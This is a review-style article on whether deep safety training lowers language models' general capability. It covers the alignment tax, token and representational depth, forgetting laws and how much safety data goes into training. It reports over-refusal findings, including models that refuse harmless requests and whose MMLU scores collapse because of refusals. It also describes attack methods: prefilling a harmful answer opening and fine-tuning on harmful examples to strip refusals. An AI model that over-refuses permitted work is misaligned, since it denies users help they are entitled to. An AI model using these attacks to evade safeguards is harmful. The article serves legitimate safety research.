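# Does deep safety training cost a language model its general capability?

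## What deep safety training is and how its cost is counted

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, from which it learns grammar, facts, programming and chemistry, and some of what it learns is dangerous. Safety training is whatever developers do during training to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The safety tax, also called the alignment tax, is the general capability the model loses in the process.

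Much ordinary safety training seems to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests while leaving the dangerous knowledge in place. Deep safety training either changes the model's internal representations (the patterns of activity that encode what it has learned) so heavily that further training does not easily undo the change, or keeps the hazardous knowledge from forming at all. Whether this has to reduce general capability is partly an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a loss.

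### From raw text to an assistant

Developers build a language model in stages, and few publish the full process. For its Olmo 3 models, the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate models from every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*), so anyone can check which stages include safety training.

The first stage is pretraining. The model is trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web text and academic papers. After each batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that define the network) to make the actual next token more probable. Midtraining continues in the same way on a smaller, more selective mix. For Olmo 3, this mix was 100 billion tokens that favoured code, maths and question answering. Midtraining has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig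 and Xiong, 2025) uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes specialised data with general text.

Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, about 2.3 million of them for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. In preference tuning, it then learns from 200,000 pairs of answers to favour the better one in each. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. For maths and code, the rule can be as simple as giving 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward computed by a deterministic function like this one as a "verifiable reward". Where no such check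 exists, developers often train a second model on human preferences and use its scores as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Olmo 3's safety training begins only after the model has been trained on about six trillion tokens. Safety prompts make up about 4 percent of the fine-tuning data and 6 percent of the preference data, and the reinforcement learning data has no safety category. Developers can also intervene earlier, by filtering hazardous documents out of the pretraining text or adding safety material to midtraining, as several of the deepest methods do.

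### One refusal, shallow and deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, for detailed instructions on breaking into someone's house. The model answered "I cannot fulfill your request" and continued to refuse. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, it opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time.

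The researchers then took the base version of the model, which had no safety training, and made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent without any change to the model's weights. Any model trained on internet text can predict how text continues after an apology. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by making the apology likely without changing the rest of the model.

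To see whether real safety training takes the shortcut, Qi and colleagues used KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's. For a single next token, with probabilities $P$ from one model and $Q$ from the other, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give the next token the same probabilities. In an invented example, the chat model opens with "I" 90 percent of the time and "Sure" 10 percent, and the base model does the reverse. The divergence at that position is about 1.76. If both models give the same probabilities twenty tokens later, the divergence there is 0. Qi and colleagues fed harmful requests with harmful answers to the base and chat versions of the Llama and Gemma models, and found that the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.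 This means that once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

This makes the training easy to get around. When the researchers wrote the first few tokens of a harmful answer for the model, its attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack) rose from near zero to over 50 percent. The training is also easy to remove. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5 percent to 76.4 percent after four weight updates and to 87.9 percent after six. Relearning resistance, the amount of further training needed to bring back a removed behaviour or capability, was therefore close to zero.

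Qi and colleagues call safety training deep if the model can recover from a bad start. Such a model would break off and refuse even if it were made to begin its answer with "Sure, here's a detailed guide". That is an improvement, but a model could learn to do this and still keep all its knowledge of locks. Safety training that is deep in a stronger sense would produce a model that doesn't give a burglar useful help even after somebody has fine-tuned it on harmful answers, because the representations behind that help have changed or never formed.

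The models in these experiments are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so they may not show how shallow today's safety training is. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats it as known that safety training departs from the base model almost only over the first few tokens. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, are more careful. They class the idea that safety training changes outputs without fully changing representations as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions. Their caution seems right for the KL divergence evidence, since KL divergence compares only outputs. The fine-tuning result is better evidence. Six updates amount to fewer than four passes over 100 examples, which is hardly enough to teach a model eleven kinds of harm from scratch, so the model presumably had the knowledge already.

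### The tax as a subtraction

The idea of an alignment tax is older than its use for benchmark scores. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry lists a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the development time that alignment would add. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested whether alignment lowers performance by placing a long prompt of example conversations before coding problems. Small models did worse with the prompt and the two largest did better, so they used the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found a tax that came from training rather than a prompt. Their RLHF model, InstructGPT, scored lower than plain GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. Mixing pretraining text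 back into the training recovered most of the loss.

The definition that researchers now use is a subtraction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, who propose a gradient-projection method for lowering the tax, write it as

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{tax}}=\Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{pre}};\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{eval}})-\Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{safe}};\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{eval}})$$

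Here $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ stands for the model's weights before safety training, $\theta_{\mathrm{safe}}$ for the weights after it, $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{eval}}$ for a set of general tests, and $\Phi$ for the score on them. For example, a hypothetical model might score 72 on general knowledge, 54 on maths and 42 on coding, an average of 56. If it scores 73, 54 and 35 after safety training, the average falls to 54, so the tax is 2 points. A negative tax would be a bonus, meaning that the average rose.

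The measured loss depends on which model is used as the "before". Sun and colleagues define $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ as a pretrained model, but their experiments start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training by their developers. Their figures therefore measure the capability lost to safety training added after that post-training. Any further training also shifts scores somewhat, whatever its content, and Sun and colleagues list data curation and optimiser settings among the possible causes of a drop. The cleanest comparison is with a second model that received the same training minus the safety part, but few studies can afford to train one.

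### Five things that go by the name of cost

Training a model so that it cannot help anyone build a biological weapon can make at least five different things worse, and people often treat them as one.

| Cost | What it would look like here | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Intended loss | The model no longer knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous | WMDP |
| Adjacent loss | It also gets worse at undergraduate virology | The biology subjects within MMLU |
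| General loss | It gets worse at algebra or at writing code | MMLU as a whole, GPQA, maths and coding tests, loss on ordinary text |
| Over-refusal | It declines to explain how a flu vaccine works | OR-Bench-Hard, FalseReject, PHTest |
| Extra computation | Training takes longer, or each answer does | Processor hours, delay per answer |

Intended loss is the purpose of the training, so it should not count towards the tax. The usual test for it is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that serves as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. MMLU has the same format and covers 57 academic subjects. A researcher who removes hazardous knowledge from a finished model hopes its WMDP score will fall towards 25 percent and its MMLU score will stay the same.

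Such removal usually uses two sets of text. The forget set contains the knowledge to remove, and the retain set contains material on which performance must stay the same. The training objective includes a retain loss, a term that penalises change on the retain set. Adjacent loss occurs in knowledge close to what is being removed. For example, if the retain set contains no undergraduate virology, nothing in the objective directly protects the model's knowledge of that subject.

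General loss has a measure that needs no exam questions. Liu and colleagues take ordinary web text that the model has never seen and check how much worse the model has become at predicting it:

$$\Delta_P=J_P(\theta_{\mathrm{after}})-J_P(\theta_{\mathrm{before}})$$

where $J_P$ is the average prediction error (the cross-entropy loss) on text like that of pretraining. The measure picks up drift that no particular exam covers. It is hard to interpret, though. The differences that Liu and colleagues report between training recipes mostly lie in the hundredths, on losses of around 3, and nobody can say offhand which task a model will fail because of a rise of 0.03.

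Over-refusal makes a model less helpful but not necessarily less capable, since the same model may answer well when the user rewords the request. Tests for over-refusal use harmless prompts that look harmful. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) uses five such sets, including PHTest, whose benign requests contain alarming words. These results belong alongside the attack success rate, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero.

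Ouyang and colleagues used 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for supervised fine-tuning of their largest model and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The two stages together took less than 2 percent as much computation as pretraining, and they trained the model to follow instructions in general, with safety as one part. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page defines the tax more broadly, to include developers' time.

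### What an average score can miss

Most published figures for the safety tax are averages over tests like MMLU, which can barely change even when there are substantial problems. Adjacent loss is the clearest example. If a model drops 20 points in two of MMLU's 57 subjects and stays the same in the rest, the average across subjects falls by only 0.7 points.

Gains can also cover losses. Ettinger and colleagues trained a model on a small mix of reasoning examples and then repeated the run with safety data added. The average over nine tests rose from 39.2 to 40.9, which looks like a bonus. Most of the rise came from a single test of chat quality, which went up by 14 points, while the score on the coding test HumanEval went down from 35.4 to 31.7. A developer who cares about code would call that a tax. (The reasoning mix contained little ordinary conversation, so the chat gain may owe more to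 that than to safety.)

The average may even include what safety training is meant to improve. One of the six tests in Sun and colleagues' general capability score is the HHH evaluation that Askell and colleagues introduced, which has a harmlessness category.

Multiple-choice questions also don't test some of the abilities people use. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that customers typed into their models and found that about 57 percent were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, while about 18 percent were for classification and question answering. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a model that handled a conversation over several turns worse after it was tuned to human preferences. MMLU could not have detected that decline, though a single example is little evidence of how common such declines are.

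Small differences in benchmark scores are weak evidence that safety training did or didn't reduce capability. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had become so saturated that they barely separate the best models. They also cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. On a test of 200 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A reported tax of 1 point on such a test could easily be noise, and a real tax of that size could easily be measured as zero.

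### Cheap depth or no depth

Suppose, again with invented figures, that one method lowers general capability by 0.2 points and ten updates of fine-tuning undo it, while a second lowers it by 3 points and survives ten thousand updates. Judged by the tax alone, the first is fifteen times better. But it adds almost no resistance to fine-tuning, so its low tax doesn't show how much capability a model loses when safety training is deep. A tax figure needs a measure of relearning resistance beside it, from the same model and preferably against an attacker who tried hard. Without one, a capability benchmark can't show whether the tax is low because deep training does little harm to capability or because the method may not be deep.

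## Whether a larger internal change means a larger loss of capability

In experiments so far, at least in small models, the size of the internal change is a mediocre guide to how much capability a model loses, and different measures disagree about whether a change was large. A closer link would seem natural because a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it passes from one layer to the next, carry what it has learned about algebra as well as what it has learned about locks. If changing them more always did more damage, deep safety training would reduce general capability almost by definition.

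### Three senses of depth

Researchers call safety training deep when the safe behaviour extends far into an answer (token depth), when the training changes the hidden states a lot (representational depth), or when the training is hard to undo (durability, measured by relearning resistance). Token depth protects against attacks that supply a harmful opening to the answer, and durability protects against fine-tuning. Representational depth doesn't block attacks by itself, but researchers value it because they hope it will make the training more durable.

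A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, it might refuse even at the two-hundredth token but stop refusing after ten training updates. Training on poetry might change its hidden states a lot without affecting what it knows about locks.

### Refusing later in the answer

The most direct evidence on loss of capability is for token depth. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that attacks which supply a harmful opening succeed against that model 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 23.0 percent for the original. They compare the two models only on attacks, so their figures don't measure any loss of capability from the training.

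Bach and colleagues also suggest that training corrects the first tokens of an answer most strongly because those tokens influence the prediction of every later one, and that the training signal weakens later in the answer. As a remedy, at each position in 330 harmful answers, they penalise the 100 tokens that the base model favours most relative to the safety-trained model. To protect general ability, they also train the model on maths word problems to imitate a "teacher" that exaggerates the difference between the safety-trained model and the base model.

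| Model | Attack success with a harmful opening (%) | Harmfulness after ordinary fine-tuning (%) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0 → 0.5 | 21.4 → 4.4 | 45.0 → 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1 → 14.8 | 25.3 → 12.3 | 68.0 → 68.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9 → 44.3 | 24.7 → 13.8 | 71.8 → 71.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1 → 16.4 | 10.7 → 4.7 | 73.0 → 72.7 |

(Bach and colleagues call the harmfulness measure a "Harmfulness Rejection Rate" but count lower values as better, so it presumably gives the share of harmful requests that the model answers.)

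Across five general tests and four models, the largest drop was 1.2 points. That is a small loss, although all five tests are multiple choice.

The evidence on durability is weaker. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned each model for one pass over a set of harmless instructions, which tests whether a customer would remove the safety training by accident. An attacker would use harmful examples, as Qi and colleagues did. Even with harmless data, two of the four improved models ended up with harmfulness rates above 12 percent. Increasing token depth therefore seems to reduce capability only slightly, but these results don't show how much capability a model would lose from a change that survives a deliberate attack.

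### Measuring change inside the model

The simplest measure of representational depth is cosine similarity. For the hidden states $h$ and $h'$ that a model produces at the same token before and after training, it is

$$\cos(h,h')=\frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two hidden states point in the same direction, but the measure can miss substantial changes. Suppose a hidden state consisted of two numbers, 10 and 1, and training changed the second to −1. The second number has reversed sign, yet the cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98, because the first number is much larger.

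Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange a set of texts relative to one another. Give both models the same $n$ texts, and let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the resulting hidden states. The matrix $K=XX^{\top}$ records how similar each text is to every other text inside the first model, and $L=YY^{\top}$ does the same for the second. With $H=I-\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, which subtracts the averages,

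$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\langle HKH,\;HLH\rangle_F}{\|HKH\|_F\,\|HLH\|_F}$$

where $\langle A,B\rangle_F$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. CKA equals 1 if the texts keep the same arrangement, even if training has rotated the whole arrangement, in which case the cosine similarity could be close to 0.

A third method, the probe, is a simple classifier that predicts one particular fact from the hidden states. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used CKA and probes on two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 10,000 reasoning examples without harmful content, and the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0 to 20.3 percent in the smaller model and from 13.3 to 25.3 percent in the larger. (Other models they tried did not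 become less safe while keeping their reasoning ability.) At one layer of the smaller model, the CKA distance for harmful requests was 2.27 times the distance for harmless ones. Yet the information about harm was still there, since a probe could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with 98 percent accuracy. The model had stopped acting on that information, and a second probe, for whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

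Sparse autoencoders can show internal changes in more detail. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) used autoencoders built for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to compare the model before and after fine-tuning it separately on four tasks: logical inference, maths, calling software tools, and refusing harmful requests. The raw hidden states hardly changed, with cosine similarity staying at 0.96 or above in every task and at every layer Chopra examined. The features changed much more, with similarity falling as low as 0.557 for logical inference.

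For the refusal training, the figures at layer 22 of 26 were 0.980 for the raw hidden states and 0.707 for the features. The training looks shallow if judged by the first figure alone, but fairly deep if judged by the second. A probe for knowledge of locks might well show that this knowledge is unchanged, which would also make the training look shallow. None of these measurements shows how many updates would undo the training.

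The feature scores probably overstate the change somewhat. The autoencoder learned its dictionary from the original model, and it sets any feature below a threshold to zero, so a slight shift can switch a feature off. The counts of changed features, 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, are also weak evidence for Chopra's conclusion that safety training disrupts early layers more than other training does. The procedure lists ten features for each direction of change that it flags as unusual, so the counts mostly reflect how many directions it flagged. The refusal training changed layer 7 about as much as the maths training did, with feature similarities of 0.898 and 0.894. Chopra ran no capability benchmarks, so we can't tell whether a feature similarity of 0.707 comes with any loss of capability.

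### A forgetting law and its exceptions

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did measure the loss, though after training on tasks unrelated to safety. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, and measured how much its scores fell on six general benchmarks, including MMLU and the coding test HumanEval. For each task they trained dozens of models, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by reinforcement learning. When models scored equally on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old ability, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost a good deal, most of all after maths.

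The researchers looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whichever method they used. The best was the average KL divergence between the model before training, $\pi_0$, and the model after it, $\pi$, on prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\text{forgetting}\approx f\!\left(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]\right)$$

where $f$ is a quadratic curve fitted to the results. The prediction needs no data from the old tasks. How far a model's answers to maths problems have shifted would indicate how much worse it has become at everything else.

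Testing this thoroughly on language models takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a small three-layer network instead. They trained it to label pictures of clothing and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so for a picture of a 4, the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. One supervised version taught it to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer, so the network could keep most of its existing behavior, and it forgot less.

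When the researchers plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the results for supervised training and reinforcement learning fell on a single curve, which accounted for 96 percent of the variation. They then worked out which correct labels would change the network least, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the training method mattered only because it affected how far the network ended up from where it started.

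The experiment also tested internal change as a predictor of forgetting. How far the hidden states moved accounted for 52 to 55 percent of the variation, and changes in the weights accounted for 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 percent. Supervised training, which caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, also changed those models' hidden states more. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, a variant of CKA gave a similarity to the original model of 0.56 after supervised training and 0.94 after reinforcement learning. A larger internal change can therefore accompany a larger loss without being the best predictor of it.

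Part of the theory bears on safety, although Shenfeld and colleagues don't apply it there. Let $p(S)$ be the probability that the starting model already gives an acceptable answer. Among all models $q$ that always give one, the closest has a divergence of

$$\min_{q:\,q(S)=1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=-\log p(S)$$

Among models that give only acceptable answers, the closest to the starting model drops the unacceptable answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.69 nats if the starting model refuses a harmful request half the time, and 3.9 nats if it refuses 2 percent of the time. Under idealised conditions that real networks don't generally meet, reinforcement learning converges to this closest model. When the reward is for refusing, this makes existing refusals more likely and changes little else, which sounds a lot like shallow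 safety training. The tendency to stay close to the starting model protects general capability, but it may also leave hazardous knowledge in place.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed the difference between the two training methods but found the law much less reliable. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on general knowledge, supervised fine-tuning gained 11.1 points on the target and lost an average of 38.5 elsewhere. Reinforcement learning gained 14.6 and lost nothing. Across models, methods and tasks, however, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. (This is a correlation coefficient, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentages of variation above.)

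Chen and colleagues' individual results don't always fit the law. They tried two kinds of supervised training, one on answers from a larger model and one on the model's own correct answers. In four of the six comparisons they list, the version with the larger KL divergence forgot less. The law fits even less well across tasks. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama, training on instruction following produced a divergence of 61 and a loss of 26.2 points, while training on Countdown produced a divergence of 1,255 and a loss of 24.2 points. Some of this may be measurement error, since they estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, and divergences on different tasks may not share a scale. Reinforcement learning still had a lower KL divergence and caused less forgetting than supervised training every time. KL divergence seems to be a good guide when methods differ greatly in how much they forget,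 but a poor one when they are closer together.

Some of the forgetting may be shallow. After supervised training on 10,000 Countdown arithmetic puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate on a test of conversation fell from 41.6 percent to zero. The model had probably begun to treat every prompt as a puzzle, since the training is unlikely to have erased everything it knew about conversation. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a little retraining can bring forgotten abilities back. Two of the five tests in their average also measure safety, so part of the loss they report is in safe behaviour rather than general ability.

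### Where the change happens

A large change to a part of the model that it doesn't use for algebra might not make it worse at algebra. Li, Sen and colleagues tested this idea in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), using four models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on sentiment classification, question answering or translation, and estimated which internal connections the task depended on. They hid the key information in an input (such as the word "tedious" in a film review) and calculated how much the resulting change along each connection would affect the answer. They kept the 400 most important connections for each task.

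The layers that changed most during training were often not the layers that contained these connections. But the more components two tasks shared, the more training on the first tended to harm performance on the second. Li and colleagues then froze the shared components and trained only the rest of the model, which recovered part of the lost performance on the second task. This makes it more likely that changes to shared components cause some of the harm, though other changes presumably contributed, since the recovery was only partial. Freezing also limits how much a model can change, so the fair comparison is with freezing an equal number of components chosen at random.

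Overlap also predicts changes in performance only roughly. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, training on restaurant and business reviews changed performance on a translation set by 87.3 percent, while training on question answering changed it by 3.8 percent, though the overlaps were almost the same, at 27 and 28 percent. After training on reviews, which required one-word verdicts, the model may simply have stopped writing full sentences.

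Zhu and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they measured how far reasoning training shifted hidden states along the direction that separates refusing from complying. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average shift across the relevant layers was clearly away from refusal. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the average was close to zero because shifts in different layers cancelled out, yet harmful answers increased nearly as much as in the 7-billion-parameter model.

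### From maths and translation to safety

Most of this evidence comes from training that had nothing to do with safety.

| Study | Use of safety data | Measure of change | Test of general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach and colleagues | Training and testing | Output probabilities | Five multiple-choice or yes/no tests |
| Chopra | One of four training tasks | Hidden states and sparse features | None |
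| Shenfeld and colleagues | None | Output probabilities, hidden states, weights | Six general benchmarks |
| Chen and colleagues | Testing only | Output probabilities | Knowledge, maths, instruction following |
| Li and colleagues | None | Attention patterns and layer outputs | Other language tasks |
| Zhu and colleagues | Measurement only | CKA, probes, movement along a safety direction | Science and maths |

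Bach and colleagues come closest to testing the forgetting law on safety. Before they built their training method, they tried penalising the same tokens during generation, without changing the model's weights. On harmful requests, the KL divergence from the base model rose from about 1.8 to 10 at the start of an answer, and from about 0.5 to 6 later on. MMLU fell by only 1.2 points. The largest drop, 4.7 points, was on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, which is close to the behaviour the penalty targets. So a model's behaviour on harmful requests can change greatly while its exam scores hardly move, although this experiment can't show what training would do to the weights.

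One would expect that pattern if the location of a change inside the model matters more than its size. Deep safety training would then mainly weaken knowledge adjacent to the hazardous material and do very little harm to algebra. A method could also rewrite a great deal inside a model with only a modest loss of capability, provided that the hazardous knowledge is reasonably separate from the rest.

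## How much safety data is used and what it is mixed with

Meta tested whether adding safety data would make its Llama 2 chat models less helpful (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and raised the number of safety examples in steps from zero to about 100,000. The models' answers to risky prompts became much safer, while their average helpfulness score stayed about the same. The models also refused more harmless requests, mainly ones that sounded dangerous. The researchers suspected that helpfulness held up because the models already had so much helpfulness data.

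The helpfulness score came from a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about knowledge or reasoning. As the safety data grew from zero to 100,000 examples, its share of the mix also rose from zero to 10 percent.

### Why volume and proportion are hard to separate

With $S$ safety examples and $G$ general ones, the safety share is

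$$p=\frac{S}{S+G}$$

No experiment can change the amount of safety data, $S$, and nothing else. If a researcher adds safety data and keeps the amount of general data, $G$, fixed, the safety share of the mix, $p$, also rises. Increasing $S$ and $G$ in the same proportion keeps $p$ constant but makes training longer. If the researcher instead keeps $S$ fixed and removes general data, $p$ rises, but the model gets less training overall and less practice at ordinary tasks.

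If safety training has made a model unhelpful, the remedy depends on whether the problem is the amount of safety data or its proportion of the training data. The developer could remove safety data in the first case, or keep all of it and add general data in the second.

### Adding more safety data

Small amounts of safety data can have a visible effect. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* that 2,000 preference examples cut attack success rates by 10 to 30 percent in Llama and Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters. The training cost about $3 for an 8-billion-parameter model and $20 for the largest.

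Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used much the same design as Meta at larger volumes in *Equilibrate RLHF*, with less encouraging results. They mixed up to 60,000 safety examples with about 260,000 general ones. As they added safety data to Qwen2-7B-Instruct's training, the model's safety fluctuated instead of steadily improving, and its average score on 11 public datasets tended to fall. They call the resulting model "over safe" rather than "truly safe".

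To find out why, Tan and colleagues sorted harmful prompts by whether they contained harmful content, harmful intent or both. Safety soon levelled off on prompts with only harmful intent, such as veiled insults, but kept rising on prompts with explicit harmful content. They think safety on explicit content depends more on knowledge. Responding safely to such prompts requires knowing, for example, that acetomorphine is heroin and acetaminophen is an ordinary painkiller, which learning to refuse doesn't teach.

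They then chose 14,000 safety examples, of which 10,000 had explicit content, 3,000 had only harmful intent and 1,000 had both. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on these gave safe answers to 90.2 percent of a set of real-world harmful prompts, compared with 77.5 percent after ordinary preference tuning on 60,000 examples. It also had the higher average on the general datasets. These gains can't all be attributed to the sorting, because the 14,000-example run also used a modified training method that ignores the less important parts of each example, and its share of safety data was lower, at about 5 percent instead of 19. The decline at high volumes could reflect either lost ability or new refusals, since both lower an average over 11 datasets.

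Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, come closer to isolating the effect of the amount of safety data. For each of three existing safety datasets, they trained models on either the full set or a random 2,400 examples from it, so the composition stayed roughly the same. The table gives the share of harmless requests that each model refused, averaged across five tests.

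| Dataset | Full size | Llama 3.1 8B: 2,400 examples → full set (%) | Qwen3.5 9B: 2,400 examples → full set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 52.1 → 49.2 | 35.4 → 40.4 |
| TRIDENT-Core | 26,000 | 47.8 → 50.7 | 35.3 → 37.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 36.8 → 28.5 | 33.2 → 28.5 |

Using 8 to 11 times as much TRIDENT data changed over-refusal by at most 5 points and did not always increase it. With 109 times as much WildJailbreak data, over-refusal fell. WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts that look harmful, with helpful answers to them, while the TRIDENT sets contain only safety data. Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which over-refusal increased above 2,000 safety examples. These results are compatible with that finding if most over-refusal appears by 2,400 examples and the mix of data matters more than the amount after that.

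Li and colleagues also tested ability, though on fewer datasets. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TRIDENT-Edge lowered its average on MMLU, two maths tests and a science test from 74.8 to 73.0. Training it instead on their own 2,400 examples, half of them harmless prompts that look harmful, lowered the average to 73.6. Refusals probably don't explain these small losses, since school maths and science questions rarely sound dangerous. However, Li and colleagues did not compare these results with those of a model trained on the same amount of harmless data.

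Most of these experiments use less safety data than real post-training does. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, for example, contains roughly 90,000 safety prompts, or 4 percent of its 2.3 million examples. Only the Llama 2 and WildJailbreak runs used more, and neither included a test of knowledge or reasoning. The largest run that did was Tan and colleagues', with 60,000 examples. All three measured safety by prompting the finished model, so their scores don't show whether more safety data makes the training harder to undo.

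### Adding more general data

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, kept the amount of safety data fixed and varied its share of the training mix. They combined 4,000 pairs of harmful prompts and safe responses with 4,000, 8,000, 12,000, 16,000 or 20,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, which lowered the safety share from 50 percent to 17 percent. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each mix. With more general data, the models lost less general capability but also gained less safety.

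The choice of general data led to the same trade-off. Mixing the safety examples with LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen instructions, gave the largest gain in safety and the largest loss of general performance. OpenOrca gave a smaller gain and the smallest loss, and UltraChat also showed the trade-off. Because LIMA is so small, its mix probably also had a much higher share of safety examples, unless the researchers repeated the LIMA examples. That higher share, rather than the quality of the data, may explain part of the difference.

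For one of the mixes, with 12,000 general examples, they compared the result with training on the safety examples alone. (They ran these experiments to motivate a low-rank training method that needs no general data.)

| Model | Training data | Jailbreak success (%) | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original model | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 80.9 |
| | Safety only | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 |
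| | Safety and general | 16.3 | 68.8 | 61.4 | 79.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original model | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| | Safety only | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 | 66.3 |
| | Safety and general | 15.3 | 63.4 | 42.0 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Original model | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 | 40.2 |
| | Safety only | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 39.0 |
| | Safety and general | 29.4 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 39.9 |

Most of the drop in MMLU scores to 9.3 and 6.3 seems to come from over-refusal rather than lost knowledge. Guessing would give 25 percent, so a model that scores 9 percent must often be failing to give an answer. When Mou and colleagues read the outputs, they found frequent refusals of harmless instructions. Another of their models, Llama after preference tuning on safety data alone, scored 11.8 on MMLU but kept its original maths score of 45.8.

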